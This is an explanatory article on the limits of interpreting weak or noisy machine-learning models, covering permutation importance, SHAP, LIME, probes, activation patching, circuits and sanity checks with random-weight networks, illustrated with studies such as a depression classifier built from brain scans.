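# What interpreting a weak or noisy model can and cannot reveal

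## What does it mean to interpret a model, and when is a model weak or noisy?

Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained machine-learning model does and how it does it. Some methods score how much a prediction depends on each input. Others examine the numbers a neural network computes between input and output. Almost all of these methods return an answer for any model, and the answer can look much the same whether the model predicts very well or very poorly. This is a problem for interpreting weak models, which do little better than chance on the task a researcher wants to explain, and noisy models, whose outputs or internals change a lot with things that should not matter, such as the random numbers used to start training.

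Psychiatry supplies a good example of a weak model. Goya-Maldonado, Erwin-Grabner and colleagues (2025), in *Classification of major depressive disorder using vertex-wise brain sulcal depth*, tried to tell people with depression from healthy people by the shape and thickness of the brain's outer layer. They pooled scans of 7,012 people from 31 sites and trained, among other things, a linear support vector machine. This is a classifier that multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds up the results and gives a diagnosis according to which side of a threshold the total falls. Its balanced accuracy was 55%. (Balanced accuracy averages the hit rate among patients and the hit rate among healthy people, so blind guessing scores 50%.)

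Suppose an analyst puts the measurements on a common scale and sorts them by the size of their weights. The depth of some fold of the brain ranks first, and the analyst has to decide what the ranking means.

The classifier's 55% balanced accuracy reflects some real signal, but that signal is probably not the brain's marks of depression. With this many people, the sampling error is only about 0.6 percentage points, if one treats them as independent. When the researchers tested the classifier on sites it had never seen, accuracy dropped to 53%, and they interpreted the drop as a site effect, meaning that the model had partly learned differences between hospitals. An earlier study by the same consortium, *Multi-site benchmark classification of major depressive disorder using machine learning* (Belov, Erwin-Grabner and colleagues, 2024), reported about 62% accuracy on 5,365 people, but about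 52% after statistically evening out the differences between sites. Four of that study's 30 cohorts contained patients and no healthy controls, so a classifier could improve its accuracy by picking up the quirks of those four cohorts' scanners, without any information about depression.

### Three things an explanation can be about

The analyst's ranking could describe this one trained model. It could describe models trained the same way, but on a new sample of people or from a different random start. Or it could describe the world the data came from, which here means the relation between brains and depression.

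The ranking describes this one model exactly, because the weights are the model and anyone can check that changing the top measurement moves the total the most. It may or may not describe other models trained the same way, and only retraining would settle that. Even though it is right about this model, it may be worthless as a description of depression.

Whether an interpretation should explain the model itself or what the model was trained to predict depends on who is asking. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, contrast a loan applicant with a cancer biologist. The applicant wants to know why the bank's model refused the loan, so the explanation should describe that model, even if it is a bad one. The biologist wants to know which genes drive the response to a drug and has no interest in any particular model. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues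 (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, call these two goals model audit and scientific inference, and criticize interpretability research for often conflating them.

Statisticians have a compact way to write the distinction down. Let m be the trained model, f the true relation in the world, and Ψ whatever the explanation method computes, for instance one input's importance score. Training is partly random, so m is one draw from all the models that the same procedure could have produced. Golchian and Wright (2025), in *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, building on work by Molnar and colleagues, split the expected error of the explanation as follows:

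E[(Ψ(m) − Ψ(f))²] = (E[Ψ(m)] − Ψ(f))² + Var[Ψ(m)]

Here Ψ(m) is the explanation of this model, E[Ψ(m)] is the average explanation over models trained the same way, and Ψ(f) is the explanation one would get from the truth. The variance term measures how far one model's explanation typically is from that average. The squared term, the bias, measures how far the average is from Ψ(f).

Ψ(m) itself usually has to be estimated from a finite number of examples, which adds further error. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (Heiß, Bögel and colleagues, 2026) examines plots of how a model's average prediction changes with one input, and splits their error into four components: bias and variance from the model, and bias and variance from the estimation. The split is useful because each component needs a different remedy. Using more examples to compute the plot reduces the estimation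 variance, which for the simplest kind of plot is inversely proportional to the number of examples. Retraining the model and averaging the resulting plots reduces the model variance. Neither reduces the model's bias, so the average of a hundred explanations can be stable and still be wrong about the world.

*Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) argues that when importance scores are meant to describe the world, the model's own estimation error is the main source of inaccuracy, at least under the slow learning rates its analysis assumes. This is a problem for anyone explaining a weak model, though its severity depends on why the model is weak.

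Researchers who interpret a language model mostly want to learn about that model and related ones, rather than about English grammar, for example. But interpreting a model can also be a way to learn about the world. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on network internals, mentions chess and Go models as cases where the internals might hold knowledge that people lack.

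### Why models are weak, and where noise comes from

A model can predict badly for several quite different reasons, and an accuracy of 55% does not distinguish between them.

A model may be weak because it had too few samples to learn from. Some inputs then correlate with the outcome by chance and the model uses them, but a new sample would produce different chance correlations. A model may also be weak because the data lack inputs that matter. This is often less harmful to interpretation, since the model can still weigh the remaining inputs correctly, although an input that correlates with a missing one will be given some of the missing input's importance. Lee, Baruzzo and colleagues (2024), in *Validity of Feature Importance in Low-Performing Machine Learning for Tabular Biomedical Data*, degraded models in both ways. In synthetic data, removing inputs preserved the importance ranking of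 the rest, while removing samples disrupted it. Results on six real medical datasets were more mixed.

Noisy labels are a third cause, and they can make a good model look weak. Suppose each recorded diagnosis is wrong with probability p, regardless of the brain scan. Then the chance that a given scan carries a "depressed" label is p + (1 − 2p) times the chance that the person really is depressed. Every real association shrinks by the same factor, 1 − 2p, so their order stays the same. With p = 0.45, a classifier that always gave the true diagnosis would agree with the labels only 55% of the time. The associations would also be a tenth as strong, so they would take roughly a hundred times as many samples to estimate as reliably. If the errors do depend on the inputs, say because one clinic over-diagnoses, the associations may not all shrink by the same factor, and their order can change.

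When a model is weak because it has had too little training, an accurate explanation of it may describe a stage that further training will overwrite. More training won't fix a network that is too small to represent the true relation. Other networks with the same architecture will tend to fail in the same way, so agreement between them is little evidence that they are right.

Choosing the wrong sort of model can cause the same kind of failure. Chen (2026), in *A Statistical-Finance Benchmark for Same-Day Directional Stock Prediction*, used five recent prices of a US stock index fund to predict whether it would close above the previous day's close. XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, got the direction right 58% of the time, compared with 53% for always answering "up". Plain logistic regression reached 71% from the same five prices, so most of the weakness lay in the model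 rather than the inputs. The XGBoost model's importance ranking looks sensible, with this morning's opening price and the latest earlier prices at the top. But that model forecasts a price, which the analyst then converts to "up" or "down". Any model that forecasts a price level would rely on this morning's price, so the ranking may have very little to do with direction, the intended target.

One source of noise is the training seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. A new seed gives a new model, so conflicting explanations of two models trained with different seeds may both be correct. Some interpretability tools also have their own seed, because they involve training a second, smaller model. If changing that seed changes the explanation while the model under study stays frozen, the explanation is unsettled even for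 that one model.

Another source is the sample of examples, or prompts for a language model, on which the researcher runs the analysis. The last is the analyst's choice of settings. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat sensitivity to the sample as variance and sensitivity to the settings as a lack of robustness. Using more prompts will reduce the variance but won't make the result less sensitive to the settings.

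Even an analyst's routine choices can distort an interpretation. Golchian and Wright took a dataset of 1,599 red wines with quality ratings, deleted 40% of the values at random and replaced them with each column's average. The prediction error rose only from 0.41 to 0.48, but the importance of alcohol, the top input, came out drastically too low. Some choices do little harm, however. In simulations by Heiß and colleagues, computing explanations on the same data that trained the model added negligible bias, though they had expected it to cause trouble. A deeper worry is a lack of identifiability, meaning that several incompatible explanations may fit the evidence equally well even with unlimited data. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, see this as the root of much of this fragility in interpretations.

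Weakness and noise can occur separately. A network that is too small may give the same poor answers with every random seed, and two excellent models may reach the same accuracy by relying on different inputs.

### The main methods

The support vector machine needed no special method because its weights could be read directly. Freiesleben and colleagues use data on Portuguese school grades to illustrate why this is unusual. Their linear model has a weight of 0.77, which means it predicts 0.77 extra points in mathematics for every extra point in Portuguese. A three-layer neural network with all the available inputs cuts the squared error from 16.0 to 8.9, but no single weight in it corresponds to anything about pupils. Such a model has to be probed indirectly, and researchers have developed several ways to do so.

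**Input attribution** scores how much each input contributed to an output. The simplest version, permutation importance, shuffles one input across the dataset and measures how much the model's error grows. Shapley values, which come from game theory, are calculated by adding inputs to the prediction one at a time. An input's score is the change in the prediction when it is added, averaged over every possible order. SHAP is the popular software for computing these scores. For a linear model with independent inputs, an input's score is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. For example, if f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, every average is 0 and every input equals 1, the scores are 1, 2 and 3.

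When inputs are correlated, the scores depend on what stands in for the inputs that have not yet been added. One option ignores the correlations and fills in values independently of the inputs already known. The other fills in values that are likely given the known ones. Chen, Janizek and colleagues show how much the two approaches can differ. They trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, leaving out body mass index. The correlation-aware scores still gave body mass index credit, which is false as a claim about the model, since it never received that input, but reasonable as a claim about the data. In a second test they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000, and the correlation-aware scores recovered more of the true genes. *Null importance* (2026) makes the general point that whether an input is important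 always depends on the question, the process that produced the data and the algorithm.

**Probes** are small classifiers, often logistic regressions, that predict a property of an input from a network's activations, the numbers its internal units take on for that input. To train one, a researcher collects activations for many sentences and labels each sentence for the property, such as whether its subject is plural. If the probe succeeds, the property can be decoded from that part of the network, but the probe alone cannot show whether the network uses the property.

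**Activation patching** changes a model's internal activations to test directly whether the model uses the information in them. The standard example is the indirect object task, which Wang and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. The prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary". A language model gives every possible next word a raw score, called a logit, before turning the scores into probabilities. The logit difference is the score of the right answer minus the score of a chosen wrong one, here Mary minus John. A difference of 3 makes Mary about 20 times as probable as John. A model with a difference of 0 is weak on this task because it has no preference between the two names.

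To patch, the researcher runs the model on this prompt and again on a corrupted one, for instance with Mary as the giver, so that John becomes the right answer. They then repeat the first run but replace a single internal activation with its value from the corrupted run. If the logit difference falls from 3 to 1, that component's score is −2. Many studies go the other way and restore clean activations into a corrupted run, which reverses the logic but serves the same purpose. In the notation of Méloux and colleagues, the score for a component e is

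S(e) = Y(x, Mₑ(x′)) − Y(x, Mₑ(x))

where Y is the logit difference, x the clean prompt, x′ the corrupted one, and Mₑ the activation of e. The score belongs to a pair of prompts as much as to the component, and a different corruption can give a different number.

Researchers find a **circuit** by doing this at scale. They score every connection in the network on many prompts, average the scores, and keep a small set of high-scoring connections as the part of the network that carries out the task. Exact scoring takes separate runs for every connection and every prompt, so most work on larger models relies on faster approximations. Researchers usually check a circuit's faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour on the task. Because this check compares the circuit with the model rather than with the right answers, a circuit can be perfectly faithful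 to a model that guesses.

**Sparse autoencoders** deal with a different obstacle, which is that single units in a network rarely stand for one thing. Freiesleben and colleagues reproduce a well-known case from an image classifier in which one unit responds to cats' heads, car bodies and bees. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector a as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

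a ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

The directions d are the features, b is a constant offset, and training pushes most of the strengths z to zero for any given input while keeping the sum close to a. People, or now often language models, then name each feature after reading the texts that activate it. The dictionary is also trained, with its own seed and settings.

### Measures, baselines and a family of test models

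The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two circuits or two sets of features. It divides the number of items in both sets by the number in at least one, so it is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. Two circuits of ten connections each have an index of 8/12, or 0.67, if they share eight connections, and only 5/15, or 0.33, if they share five. The index also depends on the circuits' relative sizes. A circuit of five connections that lies entirely inside one of twenty scores only 0.25, although the two are compatible.

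For single scores, the usual measure of variability is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean. A connection whose score averages 0.2 across prompts with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a coefficient of 0.5. A coefficient above 1 means that the standard deviation is larger than the average effect. The coefficient can become very large as the mean approaches zero, so a large value from a weak model may only reflect a very small effect.

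When researchers have only one sample, they use the bootstrap to see how much a result depends on it. They redraw the dataset from itself with replacement many times and repeat the analysis on each redraw. The redraws overlap, so they agree with one another more than fresh samples would. Golchian and Wright therefore apply a standard correction when they average explanations over k retrained models. They multiply the observed variance by 1/k plus the ratio of test to training examples, instead of by 1/k alone. With 15 models and a test set a third the size of the training set, the corrected variance is six times the uncorrected one.

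A randomised baseline shows what an interpretation method finds when there is nothing to find. The researcher runs the same analysis on a network with random weights, or on random directions in a trained network.

Much of the work on how mechanisms form during training uses Pythia, a suite of language models that the research group EleutherAI released in 2023. It comes in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained every size on the same text in the same order, and then again on a version of that text with the duplicates removed. For each model it published 154 checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights. One is from before training began, ten are from steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and the rest are from every thousandth step up to 143,000. The checkpoint from before training can serve as a randomised baseline, and the early ones as weak models to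 compare with their stronger successors. Each model in the original suite comes from a single training run, so a finding that a mechanism appears at step 4,000 is established only for that run. Researchers needed a later set of runs with other random seeds, the PolyPythias, to learn which of these findings hold more widely.

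## Can a model that predicts poorly still show which inputs matter?

Many analysts won't interpret a model until it predicts well. The statistician Leo Breiman gave the classic reason in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001). A fitted model tells the analyst about its own mechanism, he argued, and this carries over to nature only if the model imitates nature well. His test of the imitation was prediction on new data. He gave the example of a set of hepatitis patients, where a random forest predicted survival better than logistic regression did and also ranked different variables at the top. (A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each grown on a random resample of the data.)

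Murdoch and colleagues (2019), in *Definitions, Methods, and Applications in Interpretable Machine Learning*, include predictive accuracy among their criteria for a good interpretation. They define it as how well the model captures the relation in the data, and distinguish it from descriptive accuracy, which is how well the interpretation captures the model. An interpretation meant to describe the world can fail on either count.

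Applied studies often turn the rule into a cut-off. *Stratifying the Digital Divide* (2026), a study of how social and economic conditions relate to internet performance, fits a separate model to each subset of the data and discards any that explains less than 10% of the variance. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025) presents importance scores mainly for the best of its five models and warns that interpreting a poor one may have little practical value. Yet whether players could communicate was the most important input in all five models, and the directions of the effects were generally consistent, although the order of the remaining inputs varied.

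Requiring a minimum accuracy before interpreting a model only makes sense for claims about the world. A loan applicant still needs to know why a model that predicts poorly rejected their application. Even for claims about the world, a cut-off doesn't distinguish between causes of low accuracy.

### Permutation importance near chance

Permutation importance shows what a low score does to an interpretation. Let s be the model's score on some dataset, and let sⱼₖ be its score after the k-th random shuffle of input j. With K shuffles, the importance of input j is

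Iⱼ = s − (sⱼ₁ + … + sⱼₖ + … + sⱼ_K)/K

The documentation page *Permutation feature importance*, from the Python library scikit-learn, explains that shuffling an input breaks its link to the target, so the resulting drop in the model's score indicates how much the model depends on that input. More exactly, the drop measures how much the score depends on the input. Suppose a classifier is right 50% of the time and bases its answers almost entirely on age. Shuffling age changes many of its answers but corrects about as many as it spoils, so the importance of age is about zero. SHAP would give age a large value, also correctly, because it divides up the model's output rather than its score.

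Permutation importance also depends on which data the analyst shuffles. A model that has memorised its training examples can score 90% on them and 50% on new ones. Permutation importance will then be large on the training data and near zero on the new data. According to an older version of the scikit-learn page, inputs that matter only on the training set may cause overfitting.

A model with 55% accuracy is only five percentage points better than guessing, so it has little accuracy to lose when an input is shuffled. Suppose there are 1,000 test cases and shuffling one input changes 200 of the answers. The input's importance is the number of right answers lost minus the number gained, divided by 1,000. That difference has a sampling error of about √200, or 14 answers, which is 1.4 percentage points. An input whose true importance is one point would therefore be hard to tell from a useless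 one. Repeating the shuffle averages out the randomness of the shuffling, but it doesn't reduce the sampling error from having only those 1,000 test cases.

The scikit-learn warning about weak models is only that an input with low importance for a bad model "could be very important for a good model". It doesn't imply that the inputs a bad model does use are the wrong ones.

Zhao and Williamson (2026), in *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance*, work out how far a bad model's scores can be off. They define an input's intrinsic importance as the accuracy that the best possible predictor would lose without it. Its extrinsic importance is what a particular fitted model loses. If m is the fitted model, f the best possible one, and m₋ⱼ and f₋ⱼ are their counterparts without input j, then for squared error

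extrinsic − intrinsic = E[(m₋ⱼ − f₋ⱼ)²] − E[(m − f)²]

A poor model can still give the right importance for an input if the model is equally far from the best predictor with and without that input. But a model that has failed to learn what the input does will be further from the best predictor when it has the input, so the importance comes out too low. If the model ignores the input entirely, the input's extrinsic importance is zero, regardless of its true importance.

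In simulations with 1,000 samples and 60 inputs, only two inputs affected the outcome, each with a true importance of 0.071. Comparing predictions with and without the input gave an average estimate of 0.069 for logistic regression, which was the right kind of model for these data. Three random forests, from strongest to weakest, gave 0.054, 0.050 and 0.036, so the weakest found about half of the true importance. The forests' 95% confidence intervals contained the true value at most 8% of the time, so they didn't reflect how far off the estimates were.

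### Too few samples or too few inputs

The experiments by Lee and colleagues, which degraded models by removing either samples or inputs, are a direct test of the accuracy-first rule.

The three synthetic datasets each had 10,000 samples and 20 independent inputs. The label was 1 if a weighted sum of the inputs passed a threshold, and 0 otherwise. The weights were proportional to 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20, so the true ranking of the inputs was known. The datasets differed only in the threshold, which made about 50%, 25% or 75% of the labels positive. The six real datasets had between 198 and 1,569 samples and covered inflammatory bowel disease, diabetic eye disease, heart failure, survival after chest surgery, heart abnormalities and breast cancer.

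The researchers trained random forests on 100 bootstraps of each dataset and averaged the results. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. They ranked the inputs by Gini importance, which adds up how much better the classes separate each time a tree splits on an input. They then repeatedly halved either the number of samples or the number of inputs, with smaller steps where the AUC fell sharply. They removed the most important inputs first and generally continued until the AUC fell below 0.55. At each step they compared the ranking of the remaining inputs with the original one, using Spearman's rank correlation and three other measures of agreement.

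On the synthetic data, removing samples damaged the ranking of inputs slowly while the AUC was above roughly 0.8, and quickly below that. Removing inputs had no clear effect on the ranking of those that remained, which was about as close to the original at an AUC of 0.6 to 0.7 as at high AUC.

One pair of results makes the contrast especially clear. A forest with all 20 inputs but only 10 samples had an AUC of 0.68. A forest with all the samples but only 10 inputs had an AUC of 0.62. A rule based on accuracy would prefer the first, but its importance scores varied wildly between bootstraps and barely separated one input from the next. The second forest's scores were much steadier, and most neighbouring inputs differed significantly. (That significance is best used to compare the two forests. With enough bootstraps of the same data, almost any difference in average importance becomes significant,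 including one that a new sample would reverse.)

Lee and colleagues also offer a calculation to explain the result. Suppose every input is either 0 or 1, and input j has a larger weight than input i. Most samples don't show which weight is larger. A sample is decisive only if the other inputs bring the sum so close to the threshold that j alone would push it over and i alone would not. To rank the two inputs, a learner needs at least one decisive sample with i = 1 and j = 0, and at least one with i = 0 and j = 1.

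Each of these combinations has a probability of 1/4. The chance that d decisive samples all miss the first combination is (3/4)ᵈ, and the chance that they all miss the second is the same. Adding the two counts the cases that miss both combinations twice, and these have probability (1/2)ᵈ. The chance of having both is therefore

g = 1 − (2(3/4)ᵈ − (1/2)ᵈ)

With two decisive samples, g = 1 − (1.125 − 0.25) = 0.125. With five it is 0.56, and with ten it is about 0.89.

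Decisive samples are rare, so getting even ten can take a large dataset. If the weights add up to 1, the share of decisive samples is roughly the difference between the weights of the two inputs being compared. This approximation underestimates the share when the classes are balanced, because more sums then fall close to the threshold. For weights proportional to 1 to 20, neighbouring inputs differ by 1/210, so a dataset of 100 samples contains about half a decisive sample on average. Averaging g over the possible numbers of decisive samples gives about a 1% chance that the dataset contains what is needed to rank two neighbours. For the strongest input against the weakest, the chance is about 81%. With 10,000 samples, even neighbours are almost certain to be distinguishable. A small dataset can therefore show which inputs matter a lot while leaving the order of similar inputs close to arbitrary.

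Lee and colleagues give as one reason why removing inputs does little harm that the formula doesn't include the number of inputs available to the model. This is weaker support than it looks because the calculation is a best case, as they acknowledge. It assumes either that the contributions of the other inputs are already known or that some samples match on all of them. A model that lacks half of the inputs can't identify which samples are decisive, and the missing inputs act as noise in the labels. If the missing inputs are independent of the available ones, the stronger available inputs will still shift the odds more, but detecting this takes more samples. The synthetic experiments had 10,000. With 200 patients, removing inputs could easily leave too few samples to detect the difference.

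Removing inputs preserved the ranking better than removing samples on three of the six real datasets (heart failure, heart abnormalities and breast cancer) and worse on the other three. Only two of the differences were statistically significant, with removing inputs better for heart abnormalities and removing samples better for bowel disease.

Correlation between inputs probably explains part of this, since a removed input's importance can pass to a correlated one. The researchers repeated the experiment on five of the datasets while removing highly correlated inputs in stages. In 16 of 20 comparisons, removing inputs did better relative to removing samples as the correlation decreased. But the 20 comparisons come from four similar measures on five datasets, so they are far from independent. Because the real datasets have no known true ranking, the researchers used the ranking from each full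 dataset as the reference, and that ranking may itself be unreliable for the dataset of 198 breast cancer patients.

The study has since appeared in the journal *IEEE Access*. *New article published on IEEE Access*, a summary by the Padova co-authors' research group, SysBioBig, states that a shortage of inputs preserves validity "to a much greater extent" than a shortage of samples. This is a more careful claim than saying that a shortage of inputs does no harm. *Computational Resource Optimisation in Feature Selection under Class Imbalance Conditions* provides some separate support for the result about samples. It found that importance scores varied as the researchers trained models on smaller fractions of five large datasets. The amount of variation depended on the type of model, and the scores from LightGBM, a boosted-tree method, varied least.

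### Correlated inputs and genetic data

Genetic datasets often have few samples and thousands of correlated inputs. One gene-expression dataset mentioned in *TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) has 136 observations and 12,600 genes. Shuffling the values of one of two linked genes creates combinations that never occur in patients. The model then has to extrapolate, and the resulting errors inflate the gene's measured importance, even if the model predicts well for real patients.

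In one simulation, six of the eight inputs formed two correlated blocks and the other two were independent. Permutation importance ranked the independent inputs last. A slower method, which shuffles an input only among cases with similar values of the related inputs, ranked the independent inputs first. A test called TRIP warns of this problem. It measures how far a shuffled case lies from the training cases that end up in the same branches of the forest, and compares this with the distance after shuffling a purely random input. TRIP fails when there are too many inputs, so for gene data, the genes are first compressed into a smaller number of combinations.

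Gini importance can also mislead when inputs are correlated. *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025) simulated data in which some inputs were more strongly correlated than others. Averaged over 1,000 runs, the random forest's impurity-based scores were highest for inputs that were pure noise. The synthetic inputs in Lee and colleagues' study were all independent, so their clearest result comes from a setting where this problem cannot arise.

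Analysts can reduce the problem by asking about groups of inputs instead of single ones. Zhao and Williamson analysed 611 laboratory versions of HIV to see which parts of the virus's outer protein predict whether an antibody called VRC01 can neutralise it. Their data included about 800 sequence features in 14 overlapping groups. The same three groups ranked near the top on both their intrinsic and extrinsic measures of importance: the sites where the antibody binds, the sites where the virus attaches to human cells, and sites with enough exposed surface. The researchers had expected the first two.

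The measures agreed less about individual positions in the protein. The extrinsic method gave many positions small positive scores with narrow intervals, while the intrinsic method gave wide intervals that often included zero. The agreement about groups is more convincing, though the overlap between groups limits what it can show. In a related simulation, three groups that shared informative features got identical extrinsic scores, so the method could not separate their contributions.

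High accuracy doesn't solve these problems. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that receives the same temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. The extra column adds no information, but many explanation methods will split temperature's importance arbitrarily between the two.

### How LIME can fit a model with noise

LIME is a popular method that explains a single prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the complex model's behaviour around that case. It creates many altered versions of the case and records the complex model's output for each. It then looks for an intercept b and weights w that make the following as small as possible:

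Σ π(z′) · (m(x′) − b − w·z′)² + penalty

Here x′ is an altered case in the form the model takes as input, and z′ describes the same case in features that a person can understand. The factor π gives more weight to altered cases close to the original, and the penalty favours explanations that use few features. The expression doesn't include the true label, so a good fit shows that the linear model matches the complex one but not whether the complex one is right.

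A good fit doesn't even show that the features are informative. Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing (2018), in *The Intriguing Properties of Model Explanations*, trained neural networks to recognise handwritten digits and to judge whether film reviews were positive. They then added random noise to the features LIME used for its explanations, but not to the networks' own inputs. LIME matched the networks' decisions almost perfectly at every noise level, and also when the researchers randomly removed some of the features.

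LIME fits a separate linear model for every case. Near most cases the network's answer hardly changes, so LIME can fit well by setting the intercept b to that answer, whatever the features contain. LIME can also fit well when there are more features than nearby samples, because a linear model with enough free weights can match any set of outputs exactly, even if every feature is pure noise. The weights then describe chance patterns in the noise, but they look like any other explanation. An analyst can guard against this by checking whether the linear model predicts better than the intercept alone on altered cases that LIME did not use for fitting.

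Following the accuracy-first rule would not have exposed this, since the digit network misclassified only 0.75% of test images. Al-Shedivat and colleagues recommend a different kind of network, which produces a set of linear weights for each case and must use them to make its prediction. This network's accuracy did fall as they added noise, so its accuracy showed when the features were poor.

Even in that design, high accuracy doesn't guarantee that the weights show which features matter. The network sets the weights using other information about the case, such as a satellite image when the task is to predict poverty from survey answers. If that information is enough to determine the answer, the network can learn one set of weights for each class and ignore the features. *Contextual Explanation Networks* (Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing, 2017) demonstrates this with a small artificial dataset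 where the explanations become spurious even though the classes are perfectly separable.

### Attributions where the model is uncertain

A model that is accurate on average can still be unreliable for some cases. In *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026) studied whether explanations are worse for those cases. They looked at epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data about some region of the inputs, rather than aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data. Roughly, removing samples increases epistemic uncertainty, and removing input variables increases aleatoric uncertainty. For random forests, they estimated epistemic uncertainty from how much the trees' predictions varied.

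To see whether attributions drift towards noise, they added between one and ten random inputs for every real one and retrained the forests. They then computed SHAP values for 50 test cases with low uncertainty, 50 with high uncertainty and 50 at random. Their measure was signal mass, the share of the total attribution that goes to the real inputs:

signal mass = (sum of |φᵢ| over real inputs) / (sum of |φᵢ| over all inputs)

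where φᵢ is the SHAP value of input i. If the real inputs' absolute values add up to 0.6 and the noise inputs' add up to 0.2, the signal mass is 0.75. It was consistently higher for the low-uncertainty cases. For the high-uncertainty cases, attribution shifted substantially towards the noise inputs, and the random cases were in between.

Some of this shift may come from the way SHAP values add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. When the forest is undecided, that difference is often small, and the real inputs may have small SHAP values too, so the same amount of noise makes up a larger share. Even so, the top few inputs for such a case are more likely to be noise.

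The high-uncertainty explanations were also less stable. The researchers made small changes to the inputs and used Kendall's τ to compare the SHAP rankings before and after. Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. When they dropped the most uncertain half of the cases, the average τ rose from 0.82 to 0.94 in a dataset of dry beans and from 0.88 to 0.97 in one of rice grains, but only from 0.74 to 0.78 in one of wine quality.

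The researchers attribute the weaker wine result to noise from subjective quality ratings. But the forest's estimated epistemic uncertainty was ten times higher for wine than for beans, so disagreement between trees seems to reflect noisy labels as well as a lack of data. All of these forests predicted fairly well overall, but a model that is uncertain about almost every case may have no reliable half to keep.

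### Finding the cause of low accuracy

Lee and colleagues suggest testing whether a model has enough data by retraining it on smaller and smaller parts of the dataset. If a small cut already hurts performance, the model probably needs more samples. If performance stays flat until the cuts become large, they conclude that missing inputs are the more likely problem.

The accuracy curve can also flatten because the model is the wrong type or the labels are noisy. And a model can reach its best accuracy before the ranking of its inputs has settled, because swapping two inputs of similar importance in the ranking barely affects the predictions. It therefore makes sense to plot both accuracy and the stability of the ranking against sample size.

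Sometimes the cause of poor predictions stays unclear even after a lot of work. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) examines the Fragile Families Challenge, in which many research teams tried to predict how children's lives would turn out from detailed survey data, with poor results. The teams had tried the relevant modelling approaches of the time, so the choice of model was probably not the problem. But the training set was small for the number of variables, which could explain the poor results, as could inaccurate or incomplete data. Importance rankings from those models would be hard to trust as descriptions of what shapes children's lives.

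Of the causes of poor prediction that researchers have compared directly, having too few samples damages a ranking of inputs the most, because the ranking then depends on which people happened to be in the dataset. Missing inputs can lower accuracy just as much but damage the ranking far less, as long as they are mostly independent of the remaining inputs and there are enough samples to detect the weaker signal. The depression classifier probably doesn't meet the independence condition, since it seems to have partly learned differences between hospitals. A brain fold could rank first because it helps identify the hospital, and adding more people from the same hospitals would make that ranking more stable without correcting it.

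## What do interpretability methods find in a network that has learned nothing?

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it is the extreme case of a weak model. Anything an interpretability method finds in it must come from the data, the network's architecture or the method itself. If the method finds about as much in a trained network, the finding is poor evidence of anything the trained network learned.

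In a well-known neuroscience version of this check, Craig Bennett, Michael Miller and George Wolford put a dead salmon in a brain scanner in 2009, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that significantly predicted the emotional scenes, as Méloux and colleagues recount. The analysis tested each small cube of the scan separately, without correcting for the number of tests. If a scan has 50,000 cubes and each test has a false-positive rate of one in a thousand, about 50 cubes will look significant by chance.

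### Saliency maps from random weights

A saliency map is an attribution for images that shades each pixel by how much it matters to the network's answer. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two tests for these maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018).

In the first test, the researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the saliency maps before and after. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. Such a network has memorised its answers and does no better than chance on new images. If its maps look like those of a network trained on the true labels, the maps can't explain how images relate to labels.

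The simplest map is the gradient, which measures how much the score for a class changes when a pixel changes slightly. It passed both tests. Guided backpropagation also computes the gradient, but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network. Its maps hardly changed, no matter how many layers the researchers randomised.

When Adebayo and colleagues randomised several of the network's layers, methods that multiply the gradient by the input still produced maps with a recognisable bird, although the signs of the pixel scores no longer agreed with the original ones. The bird remained visible because each score depends on the pixel's own value as well as the gradient. A black pixel has the value zero, so its score is zero whatever the gradient, and a white digit on a black background shows up even if the gradient is pure noise. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector,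 which uses no trained model, and its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result of the weight test depends on the images. The paper used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these, both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and their maps looked different from a random network's. Both methods passed, so the test gave no reason to prefer one over the other. When a picture contains a single object, a good map and a useless one may both highlight it, which leaves little difference for the test to detect.

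### Probing a random language model

Méloux and colleagues got apparently meaningful results from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, after giving it random weights. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the model and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several of the directions in which these averages varied most were correlated with whether the review was positive. A simple probe also predicted this better than chance on sentences it had not seen.

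The probe probably succeeds because even a random BERT gives each word its own vector and uses the same vector every time. The average over a sentence therefore retains some information about which words it contains, and a word like "awful" predicts a bad review. The probe does decode information present in the network, but its success reflects how film reviews are worded and doesn't show that the network learned anything about sentiment.

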